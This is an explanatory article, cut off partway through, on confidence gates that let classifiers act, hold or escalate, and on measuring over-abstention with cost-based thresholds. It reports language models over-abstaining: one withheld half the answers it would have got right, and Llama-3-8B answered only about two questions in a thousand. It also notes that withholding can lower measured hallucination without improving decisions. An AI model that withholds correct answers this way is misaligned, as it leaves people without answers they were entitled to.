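# Confidence gates that withhold too much: how classifiers decide to act, hold or escalate, and how over-abstention is measured

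## What a confidence gate decides

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labelling an email as spam or not spam, or matching a skin photograph to a diagnosis. Most classifiers return an answer every time, even when it is little better than a guess. A confidence gate sits between the classifier and whatever uses its answers. It compares a confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right, with one or more thresholds to decide whether to let the answer take effect or hold it back. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) describes the simplest form, which acts on the prediction if the score reaches the threshold and otherwise falls back to a safe default such as manual review. Older work calls this classification with a reject option, selective classification or selective prediction, and research on language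 models mostly calls it abstention.

A confidence gate can err by letting wrong answers through or by withholding correct ones. People tend to find the wrong answers eventually, but they usually miss the withheld correct ones because nobody checks answers that weren't used.

### Acting, holding and escalating

Acting means using the classifier's output without review. Anything else is abstaining, or withholding. A system can hold the output until a stated condition is met, such as the arrival of a missing laboratory result, or until a deadline passes. It can escalate, which means passing the case to a person or a more capable system to decide. Or it can refuse to give an answer.

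Holding and escalating suit different kinds of doubt. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them for software agents that buy things or run industrial processes on someone's behalf. Before the agent takes a consequential step, each mandatory check returns pass, fail or unknown, and the combined results lead to one of four decisions: allow, deny, hold or escalate. The agent holds if waiting can resolve an unknown, and the hold must record what will end it, a deadline, and what happens when the deadline passes. The agent escalates if the unknown concerns authority and a route to review exists. The escalation must name someone entitled to decide, and it blocks the original action until there is a fresh decision. If both apply, escalation takes precedence. These checks concern permission and policy more than statistical confidence, and the paper offers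 constructed designs, not results from a running system. The requirements for holds still apply to classifiers, because a hold with no deadline is in effect a refusal that nobody has decided on.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), an automated judge called JEV assesses every item. If its confidence reaches the threshold, its verdict is final. Otherwise, the item goes to a stronger automated judge, which doesn't see JEV's verdict and replaces it with its own. The operator pays for the stronger judge only on the escalated items. A human reviewer in the stronger judge's place may know things the model cannot, such as the result of an extra medical test. But Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) point out in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* that asking a person can have a cost even when the person's answer is correct.

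### Where the idea came from

The reject option goes back to machines for reading print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the task as a problem in statistical decision theory. Poor printing and electrical noise corrupt the characters, so a machine that must always name a character will sometimes name the wrong one. Chow's design had one channel for each character, another for rejection, and a network to compare them. The designer could minimize either the expected loss, with each decision's consequences weighted in advance, or the error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derived the best rejection rule and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection.

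The rule, as stated in *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025), is that the optimal system rejects a case when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. Chow assumed that those probabilities were known, but a classifier in use has only estimates of them. Much of the later research concerns what happens when the estimates are poor.

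El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the field its present vocabulary. They describe a system as a pair: a classifier $f$, which produces an answer $f(x)$ for a case $x$, and a selection function $g$, which in the ordinary version equals 1 if the system acts on the case and 0 if it withholds. Two quantities then characterise the system. Coverage is the share of all cases on which it acts, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases:

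$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{cases acted on}}{\text{all cases}} \qquad\qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{errors among cases acted on}}{\text{cases acted on}}$$

Coverage is $\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(X)]$ and selective risk is $R = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]/\phi$, where $Y$ is the true class and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

Coverage is the denominator of the risk formula, so selective risk is undefined for a gate that acts on nothing. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) therefore defines it only where coverage is above zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that a system can trivially reach zero risk by rejecting every input, and they asked how much coverage is possible if the system must never be wrong. They worked in a noise-free setting, where at least one of the rules available to the learner classifies every case correctly. If the number of available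 rules is finite, the learner can reject only the cases on which the rules consistent with its training data disagree, and the share it rejects shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of training examples. This guarantee does not hold when the number of rules is infinite. Even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, there are distributions of cases for which any learner guaranteed to make no errors must reject everything.

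### One thousand cases

In an invented example, a classifier answers 1,000 cases, and someone then grades every answer. The cases are sorted by confidence score into five bands of 200.

| Band (most to least confident) | Cases | Errors | Right answers | Share right | Coverage if the gate acts down to this band | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 198 | 99% | 20% | 1.0% |
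| 2 | 200 | 10 | 190 | 95% | 40% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 200 | 20 | 180 | 90% | 60% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 200 | 50 | 150 | 75% | 80% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 200 | 80 | 120 | 60% | 100% | 16.2% |

If the system acts on every case, it makes 162 errors. If the threshold lies between bands 3 and 4, it acts on 600 cases and makes 32 errors, so coverage is 60% and selective risk is 32/600, or 5.3%. The gate's operating point is the threshold together with the coverage and selective risk it produces. Each row of the table corresponds to a different threshold, with a different trade-off between coverage and selective risk.

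Withholding low-confidence cases reduces the error rate only because the score puts most of the errors at the bottom. How well a score places right answers above wrong ones, whatever its numerical scale, is called ranking. By Ruggieri and Pugnana's standard for a good score, a case with higher confidence should never carry a larger loss than a case with lower confidence. The example falls short of that, since band 1 contains two errors and band 5 contains 120 right answers, but the order of the bands is correct. If a gate with no ranking withheld 400 of the 1,000 cases at random, the expected number of errors that got through would drop from 162 to about 97, but the expected error rate among the cases acted on would stay at 16.2%. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) makes the same point about language models, that withholding answers at random lowers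 the measured rate of hallucination (confident false statements) without improving any decision.

Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the score in band 2 is 0.95 and 190 of its 200 answers are right, the score is calibrated there. If the scores in all five bands match the shares in the table, a gate that acts at 0.90 or above acts on the top three bands. If every score were 0.20 lower, the ranking would be the same, but the best band would score 0.79 and the gate would withhold all 1,000 cases. A score that ranks cases well can therefore still make the gate withhold every case, if whoever set the threshold assumed the scores were calibrated.

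One way around this is to set the threshold before deployment using a calibration set, a collection of labelled past cases kept apart from the training data. To get 60% coverage, Ruggieri and Pugnana explain, the designer puts the threshold at the score that 40% of the calibration cases fall below. The training data would be a poor substitute because a classifier's confidence on examples it has already learned may not resemble its confidence on new ones. Even a clean calibration set contains only past cases, so distribution shift, a difference between the cases met in use and those used to set the threshold, can move both coverage and selective risk away from their planned values.

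### Ambiguous cases and novel cases

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to doubt a classifier's answer, ambiguity and novelty.

An ambiguous case lies near the boundary between classes, where the classifier cannot recover the true relation between the features and the answer. Often the classes overlap: two patients with identical test results have different diseases, perhaps because the test that would tell them apart is missing from the record. Sometimes the model is too simple for the pattern, like a straight line fitted to a curved boundary. More training data of the same kind fixes neither problem. A novel case is unlike anything in the training data. It may come from a broken sensor, an attacker trying to mislead the classifier, a change in the world since training, or a situation nobody thought to collect data on.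 Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a health-care system with a gate for novel cases, which avoids predictions for patients younger than those in its training data.

Conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single answer, gives different outputs for ambiguous and novel cases. It tries each possible label on the new case, measures how unusual the pair is compared with past examples, and keeps every label that isn't too unusual. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues apply this to problems with two classes and act only when exactly one label remains. If both remain, the case fits either class, and they reject it as ambiguous. If neither remains, the case resembles neither class well enough, and they treat it as novel. When a case is ambiguous because a feature is missing, an operator could reasonably hold it until the feature arrives. Waiting will do little for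 a case unlike any of the past examples, so escalating it to a person makes more sense.

The two kinds of doubt also require different information. A gate that detects ambiguity needs information about the classifier's answer, such as how narrowly the winning class beat the runner-up. A gate that detects novelty can use the input alone, by measuring how far it lies from the training data. This is raw-input confidence, a score computed from distance, density, image quality or missing fields, without the classifier's answer or internal state. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a "separated rejector", a filter in front of the classifier that shares no information with it. Such a filter is easy to add to an existing system, works with any classifier and avoids running the classifier on rejected cases. It often rejects less well because it cannot learn from the classifier's mistakes, and designers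 typically use it only for novelty. A classifier may answer an unusual case correctly and an ordinary one incorrectly, and a raw-input score does not directly measure whether the answer is right.

### Right answers that the gate withholds

At the 60% operating point, the gate withholds the 400 cases in bands 4 and 5. This catches 130 of the classifier's 162 errors but also withholds 270 of its 838 right answers. The false-abstention rate is the share of right answers that the gate withholds, here 32%.

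Counting the correct answers a gate withholds requires knowing what the classifier would have answered, so the system has to record a forced answer on each withheld case and somebody has to grade it. This is easy when the gate is a threshold on an ordinary classifier's output, because the answer already exists. If a filter rejects cases before the classifier runs, the operator has to run the classifier on them anyway. A language model that declines to answer has to be prompted again for an answer. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) let a model answer a factual question or abstain, then demanded a best guess after each abstention. When they told GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29% of the questions, and 22% of those answers were wrong, compared with 53% under a plain instruction to answer. But judging by the forced answers, the model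 had also withheld 53% of everything it would have got right. Meta's Llama-3-8B, given the same option to abstain, answered only about two questions in every thousand.

A gate over-abstains when it withholds cases that would have had a lower expected loss if acted on, given the information available at the time. A high false-abstention rate does not by itself show this. In band 4, three answers in four are right, but the score can't distinguish them from the wrong ones, so the gate must act on the whole band or none of it. Suppose a reviewer always finds the right answer, and one error is as great a loss as ten reviews. Acting on band 4 then produces 50 errors, equivalent to 500 reviews, while withholding it requires only 200 reviews, so withholding is the better policy even though it holds back 150 right answers. If an error is only as great a loss as two reviews, acting on the band is equivalent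 to 100 reviews, and the same gate over-abstains, although its false-abstention rate is still 32%.

A low false-abstention rate can also be misleading. A gate whose score is badly matched to the task might withhold band 1 and act on everything else. It would withhold 198 of the 838 right answers, a false-abstention rate of 24%, which looks better than 32%. But it would stop only 2 errors, and selective risk would rise to 160/800, or 20%, which is worse than with no gate. Even if one error is as bad as ten reviews, the errors from acting on band 1 would be equivalent to 20 reviews, while withholding it would require 200.

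## Setting the thresholds for acting, holding and escalating

The best threshold for a gate depends on how bad a wrong action would be, how bad withholding would be, and what happens to the withheld case. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) gives examples of how much the consequences can differ. A telephone system that misunderstands a caller may cancel a credit card or ship the wrong medicine, while abstaining only means switching the caller to a human operator. In medical diagnosis, abstaining usually means ordering more laboratory tests.

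### Chow's rule

Suppose a right action costs nothing, a wrong action costs $L$, and withholding costs $C$ whatever the case. If the classifier's answer has probability $p$ of being right, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$. Acting is therefore cheaper than withholding when

$$(1-p)L < C, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p > 1 - \frac{C}{L}.$$

This is Chow's rule. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it where it was.

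In *Learning with Rejection*, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri set the cost of an error to 1 and the cost of withholding to $c$. If $c$ is zero, the best policy is to withhold everything. If there are two classes and $c$ is at least one half, there is no reason to withhold anything, because even a random guess costs no more than one half on average. When one class is rare, they suggest capping $c$ at that class's share of the cases. For example, if 5% of transactions are fraudulent, always answering "not fraudulent" costs an average of 0.05 per transaction, which is less than withholding every transaction at a cost of 0.10 each.

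When some errors do more harm than others, the probability of being right isn't enough to decide whether to act. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form of the rule. The gate calculates the expected loss of each possible answer, chooses the answer with the lowest, and acts on it if that loss is less than the loss from withholding. Suppose that missing a skin cancer has a loss of 100, a false alarm has a loss of 5 and escalation has a loss of 4. If the chance of cancer is 10%, answering "benign" has an expected loss of 10 and answering "cancer" has an expected loss of 4.5, so the gate should escalate. If the chance of cancer is 90%, answering "cancer" has an expected loss of only 0.5, so the gate should act, even though the likelier diagnosis has a 90% chance of being right in both cases.

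### What the gate costs on the thousand cases

In the running example, let a wrong action cost 20 and a review cost 3. Reviewers are wrong 4% of the time, and their mistakes also cost 20. Escalating a case then costs

$$3 + 0.04 \times 20 = 3.8,$$

and the gate should act when $20(1-p) < 3.8$, which is when the chance of being right exceeds 0.81. A designer who assumed that reviewers never make mistakes would put the threshold at 0.85 and withhold more than necessary.

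The classifier is right on 90% of the cases in band 3 and 75% of those in band 4, so the gate should act on cases in bands 1 to 3 and escalate those in bands 4 and 5.

| Bands acted on | Cases acted on | Errors | Cost of errors | Cost of escalation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 40 | 3,040 | 3,080 |
| 1 and 2 | 400 | 12 | 240 | 2,280 | 2,520 |
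| 1 to 3 | 600 | 32 | 640 | 1,520 | 2,160 |
| 1 to 4 | 800 | 82 | 1,640 | 760 | 2,400 |
| All | 1,000 | 162 | 3,240 | 0 | 3,240 |

With the right threshold, the gate costs a third less than acting on every case. A gate that escalates every case costs 3,800, which is 560 more than having no gate. This is because the classifier is right on 83.8% of all cases, and withholding everything costs more than acting on everything whenever overall accuracy is above the threshold for acting. The cost of 3.8 per escalated case applies only if somebody reviews the case. If nobody does, the cost is the harm from leaving the case undecided, which could be much higher.

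The operator can find this threshold with rough cost estimates. Acting on the top three bands has the lowest cost of the six policies as long as escalation costs between 2 and 5 per case. If the review cost and the reviewers' error rate stay the same, this policy also remains the best for any wrong-action cost from about 14.3 to 50. A finer-grained score would make the best threshold more sensitive to the costs, but small errors in the cost estimates would still affect only the cases near it.

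Researchers sometimes set the reward for abstaining for reasons unrelated to what an operator gains or loses when a program abstains. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that choose between giving and withholding a treatment. A program that abstains receives the value of a random choice plus a small fixed bonus. The bonus improves the guaranteed rate at which the program's shortfall against the best available policy shrinks, from roughly one over the square root of the number of training cases to roughly one over the number itself. But if the bonus is larger than the real benefit of handing a case over, a program that maximises the reward will abstain too often.

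### Accepting, deferring and rejecting

Some systems can accept, reject or request more information. Yao's three-way decision model, as *CATWAY* (2026) describes it, assigns a loss to each combination of action and true state. These losses determine two thresholds on one probability. The system accepts when the probability is above the upper threshold, rejects when it is below the lower one and defers in between.

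The *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (2026) illustrates the model with a bank that loses 30 when it declines a safe applicant. Suppose the bank also loses 100 when it approves an applicant who defaults, and that an investigation costs 10 and always reveals whether the applicant is safe. If $\pi$ is the probability that the applicant is safe, approving has an expected cost of $100(1-\pi)$ and declining has an expected cost of $30\pi$. The bank should approve when $\pi$ is above 0.9, decline when it is below one third, and investigate otherwise. The range for investigation extends further above 0.5 than below it because a bad loan costs more than a lost customer.

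*CATWAY* uses the same approach for a robot that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. It separates the confidence estimate, which describes the model, from the table of losses, which reflects the operator's priorities. If interrupting people becomes a bigger problem, the operator can raise the loss for it in the table without changing the confidence estimate.

### The price of a hold

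Declining a loan settles the case, but holding and escalating both leave it open, and choosing between them requires information that the confidence score may not contain. Suppose that holding a case costs 1. With probability $h$, the wait brings new evidence, such as a missing test result, and acting then has an expected cost of 1. Otherwise somebody has to review the case after all, at a cost of 3.8. The expected cost of the hold is

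$$1 + h \times 1 + (1-h) \times 3.8 = 4.8 - 2.8h.$$

Holding is better than escalating when this is below 3.8, which happens when $h$ exceeds $1/2.8$, or about 0.36. At a lower probability, the operator usually ends up with both the delay and the review.

Suppose a classifier has a 60% chance of being right on each of two cases, and acting on either has an expected loss of 8. In the first case, a laboratory result is due and has a 90% chance of arriving, so holding has an expected loss of 2.28 and is better than escalating. In the second, the image is of a kind that nobody has seen before, and the chance of useful new evidence is 10%. Holding then has an expected loss of 4.52, so the gate should escalate immediately. Because the two cases have the same confidence score, no threshold on that score can separate them. A second threshold, with holds just below 0.81 and escalations further down,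 helps only if waiting also happens to be less useful in less confident cases.

Holding only the cases likely to benefit from a wait lowers the total cost. Suppose 100 of the 400 cases in bands 4 and 5 are waiting for a result that has a 90% chance of arriving, and the other 300 have only a 10% chance of gaining anything from a wait. Escalating all 400 costs 1,520, and holding all 400 costs 1,584. Holding the 100 and escalating the 300 costs 1,368, which lowers the cost of the whole gate from 2,160 to 2,008.

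A useful hold also raises the threshold for acting. When $h$ is above 0.36, the gate should act only if $20(1-p) < 4.8 - 2.8h$, or $p > 0.76 + 0.14h$. If a result has a 90% chance of arriving, the threshold is 0.886. An answer with an 85% chance of being right is then worth holding, although it would be worth acting on if the only alternative were a review. To use these formulas, the operator needs to estimate $h$ for each type of hold, which could be done from records of how often past holds ended with new evidence. The loss from waiting depends on queues and deadlines.

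### A cost per abstention, a cap on risk or a floor on coverage

An operator may be unable to put errors and reviews on one scale, especially if errors injure patients and reviews use up staff time. Franc and colleagues compare three ways of stating the goal:

- Put a cost on each abstention and minimise the total expected cost.
- Put a cap on selective risk and act on as many cases as possible.
- Put a floor on coverage and make selective risk as low as possible.

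Franc and colleagues prove that the same kind of gate is optimal for all three. The gate acts if $r(x)$, the expected loss from acting on case $x$, is below a threshold, and withholds if it is above. When $r(x)$ equals the threshold, the gate may have to act on a randomly chosen share of the cases to meet the cap or the floor exactly. The proof assumes that $r(x)$ is known. For the cap and the floor, they also show that this gate is optimal for any fixed classifier, provided that $r(x)$ is the expected loss of that classifier's own answers.

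The goals lead to the same gate only if the operator picks matching numbers. In the example, an escalation cost of 3.8, a cap of 32 errors per 600 actions and a floor of 60% coverage all lead to acting on bands 1 to 3. A floor of 80% would force the gate to act on band 4 too, which would raise the total cost to 2,400 because acting on that band costs 5 per case and escalating costs 3.8.

The random share is sometimes necessary, as when selective risk is capped at 5%. The top two bands have a selective risk of 3%, and adding all of band 3 raises it to 5.3%. If the gate acts on bands 1 and 2 and a random 160 of the 200 cases in band 3, it makes an expected 28 errors in 560 actions, which is exactly 5%. The total cost is then 2,232.

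This gate acts on band 3 cases, which have a 10% chance of error, even though the cap is 5%, because the cap applies to the average and the very safe cases in band 1 leave room for riskier ones. An operator who misread the cap as a limit for each case would act only on bands 1 and 2, withhold 160 more cases than the cap requires, and incur a cost of 2,520. A cap can also be too low for the gate to act on any case. Even band 1 has an error rate of 1%, so no gate built on these five bands can act and keep selective risk below 0.5%. If the system responds by withholding every case, the operator incurs a cost of 3,800.

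Setting a threshold from a cap or a floor requires less of the confidence score than setting it from a cost. Franc and colleagues show that a score that ranks cases correctly is enough to build the optimal gate, once someone has found the right cut-off from labelled cases. Comparing a score directly with 0.81 also requires the score to be calibrated.

### When the reviewer's accuracy depends on the case

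The figure of 3.8 is based on the assumption that reviewers are equally reliable on every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) drop that assumption in *Predict Responsibly* and call their approach learning to defer. The model either answers or passes the case to a decision-maker, and the aim is to minimise their combined loss. Madras et al. prove that the ordinary reject option is the special case in which the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case.

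One example is a program that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but does badly on the rare tumours that lack pigment. A gate based only on the program's confidence would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should answer despite its low confidence. Where the doctor is unusually good, the program should pass on more cases than its confidence alone would suggest. Likewise, if reviewers are biased against a group and the model is less so, the model should defer less often on that group's cases.

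Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the rule exactly for the case where all errors cost the same and asking is free. The system should defer when the expert's chance of being right on the case is at least as high as the classifier's. Their framework also allows a charge for asking. With the costs of the running example, and $q$ for the reviewer's chance of being right on the case, the gate should act when

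$$20(1-p) < 3 + 20(1-q), \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p > q - 0.15.$$

If $q$ is 0.96 everywhere, this gives 0.81, as before. Now suppose reviewers are right on 96% of the cases in band 4 but only 70% of those in band 5, perhaps because the band 5 images are too blurred to read. Escalating a band 5 case then costs 9 and acting on it costs 8, so the gate should act on bands 1, 2, 3 and 5 and escalate only band 4. This policy costs 3,000, compared with 3,200 for escalating both bands. No single threshold on the classifier's confidence could produce this policy.

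Mozannar and Sontag show that applying the rule with two separately trained models can fail when the classifier is too simple to fit all the data. In this approach, one model is the classifier, trained as usual, the other predicts when the expert will be right, and the system compares the two. In their constructed example, the cases form two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. The classifier can only separate classes with a straight line, so training it to minimise average error on all the cases will probably fit neither group well. The best system sends the larger group to the expert and fits the classifier to the smaller group alone. To find such a division, they train the classifier and the deferral rule together, by adding an extra output for "defer" and a training loss that favours this output on cases that the expert got right.

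Training a model to defer requires records of reviewers' decisions alongside the true answers. Madras and colleagues found real records hard to obtain, so they simulated decision-makers, some accurate, some biased and some inconsistent. In these simulations, deferring models improved the accuracy or fairness of the whole system. The researchers suggest that a model trained on many reviewers' decisions could work with a new reviewer, since people's mistakes often follow common patterns, but their simulations can't show how well that works with real staff.

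### The case against thresholding the classifier's own score

Cortes and colleagues show that even when the operator correctly weighs errors against abstentions, sometimes no threshold on an imperfect classifier's score makes the gate abstain on the right cases.

In their simple case, every input lies on a line. The best available classifier answers "positive" above a cut-off $\theta$ and "negative" below it, and its confidence is the distance from $\theta$. The inputs it should reject all lie below some point $\eta$. A threshold on confidence cannot isolate them, because it always rejects an interval centred on $\theta$.

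Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a classifier's confidence is the distance from its cut-off. Every case above 6 is positive, every case from 2 to 6 is negative, and cases below 2 are equally likely to be positive or negative. The best cut-off is 6, which misclassifies 10% of all cases, all of them below 2. But inputs near 0 are the furthest from 6, so the classifier is most confident where it does no better than chance. With the threshold at a distance of 4, the gate acts only on cases below 2, with a selective risk of 50%, and withholds every case the classifier can answer reliably. A threshold high enough to withhold all the cases below 2 would withhold every other case too.

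With the costs used above, acting on every case has an average cost of 2 per case, and no threshold on the classifier's confidence does better. A separate rule that withholds inputs with values below 2 lowers the average cost to 0.76. It withholds a fifth of the cases, none of which the classifier can answer reliably.

The result of Cortes and colleagues is consistent with the proof by Franc and colleagues that a threshold is optimal even for an imperfect classifier. The optimal gate puts a threshold on the chance that the classifier is wrong, which in this example is one half below 2 and zero elsewhere. Distance from the cut-off is a poor estimate of that chance. The objection is therefore to using the classifier's own score as though it were the probability of being right, and it no longer applies if a better estimate is available.

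Cortes and colleagues propose learning two functions, a predictor that gives answers and a rejector that decides when to withhold them. The rejector can be any function from its own family and need not depend on the predictor's score. Training them together can also change the predictor, because it no longer has to fit the cases the rejector removes. Their algorithms notably outperformed the best existing confidence-based method in several experiments.

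The approach has been harder to extend to more than two classes. Mozannar and Sontag cite earlier work in which simple baselines sometimes beat the training losses proposed for learned rejectors. An alternative is to treat "abstain" as an extra class with its own score and withhold whenever that score is highest. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, give an example where this does worse than a separate predictor and rejector. The cases are points on a disc divided by a straight line. On one side the classes are random, and on the other a second line separates them perfectly. A predictor and a rejector that each use one line solve the problem exactly. The extra-class design cannot do so with equally simple functions, because where it abstains also depends on the scores of the ordinary classes.

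Retraining a classifier may be impractical, so Mao and colleagues also offer a two-stage version that keeps the existing classifier and trains only the rejector. On three standard sets of small images, this version consistently did better than the leading extra-class methods, while training the classifier and rejector together did about as well as those methods. These experiments don't establish whether a learned rejector beats a threshold on a carefully calibrated score.

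## Choosing and checking the confidence score

Besides distance from a cut-off, a gate can use several scores based on the classifier's answer or internal state. These scores differ in how much computation they need and how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

### How each score works

The confidence score that takes the least computation is the top-class probability, which is the largest probability the classifier assigns to any class. A neural network usually produces these probabilities by converting its raw scores, called logits, into numbers that sum to one. Another score is the margin, the gap between the two largest probabilities. If a classifier gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02, the margin is 0.02. With probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, the top-class probability is the same but the margin is 0.25. Both scores use only the classifier's ordinary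 output.

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same task, often from different random starting points. The confidence score is higher when their answers agree. Five models take about five times as much computation to train and run as one. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) also describes a version that compares copies of one model saved at different stages of training, which avoids the extra training runs.

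Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. An operator can ask ten times, take the most common answer and use its share of the ten as the score. This requires ten full runs and a way to tell when two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

A language model can also output its confidence in words or numbers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, showed each model a question and its earlier answer, then asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This takes one more short run and works even if the operator can't see the model's probabilities. But models often give nearly every answer the same level. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Gemma 3 4B, a small Google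 model, gave the highest level 97.7% of the time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a finer score. The model starts to write its confidence as a decimal, and the score is the average of the ten possible first digits, weighted by the model's probability for each.

The model's probabilities for the words of its answer are another source of confidence. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, average the logarithm of each token's probability:

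$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(t_i \mid \text{question}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $t_1, \dots, t_m$ are the tokens of the answer. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average corresponds to a probability of 0.62 per token. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. The score requires no extra runs, but the operator needs access to the token probabilities.

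A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally, to predict whether the model's answer is right. In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) average the hidden states over the answer's tokens and fit a logistic regression to them. A probe needs labelled answers and access to the model's internals, but adds almost no computation when the model runs. In *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*, Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025) used internal activations to estimate the confidence of answers from a customer-support system for the financial industry. Using only the 16th layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B preserved accuracy and shortened the response time.

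### Calibration without ranking, and ranking without calibration

Researchers usually measure ranking with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a useless one scores 0.5. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort cases into bins by score, take the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

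The table applies three scores to the 1,000 cases of the running example. As before, an error costs 20 and an escalation costs 3.8.

| Score | Values in bands 1 to 5 | ECE | AUROC | Lowest cost at any threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated by band | 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.75, 0.60 | 0 | 0.79 | 2,160 |
| Same value for every case | 0.838 throughout | 0 | 0.50 | 3,240 |
| Badly scaled | 0.40, 0.39, 0.38, 0.37, 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 2,160 |

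The second score has no calibration error because 83.8% of the answers are right, but the gate can only use it to act on every case or on none. The third score has a large calibration error, yet a threshold between 0.37 and 0.38 gives the best gate available from these bands. An operator who compared the third score with the cost-based threshold of 0.81 would withhold everything, at a cost of 3,800.

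*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) treats calibration and ranking as independent requirements. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that stretching or squeezing a score does not change accuracy at a given coverage if the cases stay in the same order.

This limits what recalibration can do for a gate. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the logits by a constant before the model turns them into probabilities. Rabanser and Papernot found that it improved calibration but not ranking. They compared each gate with an ideal one that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. In the running example, the ideal gate could act on 600 cases without an error, while the actual gate makes 32 errors, so its accuracy is 5.3 percentage points lower. Better ranking can close only part of such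 a gap, because some of it comes from outcomes that nobody could predict from the input, a classifier too simple for the task, small samples or distribution shift.

Recalibration can make a gate worse. Histogram binning replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its bin. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), it gave the best calibration overall but lowered the AUROC in most cases. Because binning leaves only about ten different scores, the gate can no longer separate predictions within the same bin.

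### The Confidence Gate Theorem

Raising the threshold should make the remaining answers more accurate, or at least no less so. Doku gives the condition for this in the Confidence Gate Theorem, a March 2026 preprint. Accuracy among the cases acted on never falls as the threshold rises if and only if no confidence band is more accurate than the cases above it combined. Doku calls a band that breaks this condition an inversion zone.

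The proof takes a few lines. Let $A(t)$ be the accuracy among cases that score at least $t$, and take a lower threshold $s$. Let $B$ be the accuracy of the cases that score at least $s$ but less than $t$, and let $w$ be the share of the cases at or above $s$ that are also at or above $t$. Then

$$A(s) = w\,A(t) + (1-w)\,B.$$

$A(s)$ is a weighted average of $A(t)$ and $B$, so it lies between them. If $B \le A(t)$, then $A(s) \le A(t)$, and raising the threshold from $s$ to $t$ cannot lower accuracy. If $B > A(t)$ and the band contains any cases, then $A(s) > A(t)$, and raising the threshold lowers accuracy.

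Suppose a faulty score ranks band 4 of the running example first, followed by bands 1, 2, 3 and 5. At 40% coverage, the gate acts on bands 4 and 1, and 87% of its answers are right. If the operator raises the threshold until coverage is 20%, only band 4 remains and accuracy falls to 75%.

A score can meet the condition without ranking cases well. If it puts band 5 just above band 4 and orders the rest correctly, accuracy still falls at each step as coverage grows, from 99% to 97%, 94.7%, 86% and 83.8%. But at 80% coverage the gate makes 112 errors, compared with 82 for the correct order. Even a score unrelated to correctness meets the condition, because every band then has the same accuracy. Doku also gives a stricter condition, which guarantees the weaker one, that a case with higher confidence never has a lower chance of being right. Neither condition involves costs, so a gate can satisfy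 both and still withhold far more than it should.

### Tests on film ratings, shopping and hospital records

Doku expected the source of the uncertainty to determine which confidence scores work. Uncertainty can come from having too little data, as with a new customer, or from changes that old data cannot reveal, such as a shift in a customer's taste.

The first tests used MovieLens 100K, a collection of film ratings. A model predicted ratings, and the confidence score was the number of past ratings available for the user or the film, which is a raw-input score. The gate withheld the least confident predictions, from 0% to 25% of the total in five equal steps. Because ratings are numbers, Doku measured the size of the errors (the root mean square error) and counted a violation whenever it rose from one step to the next.

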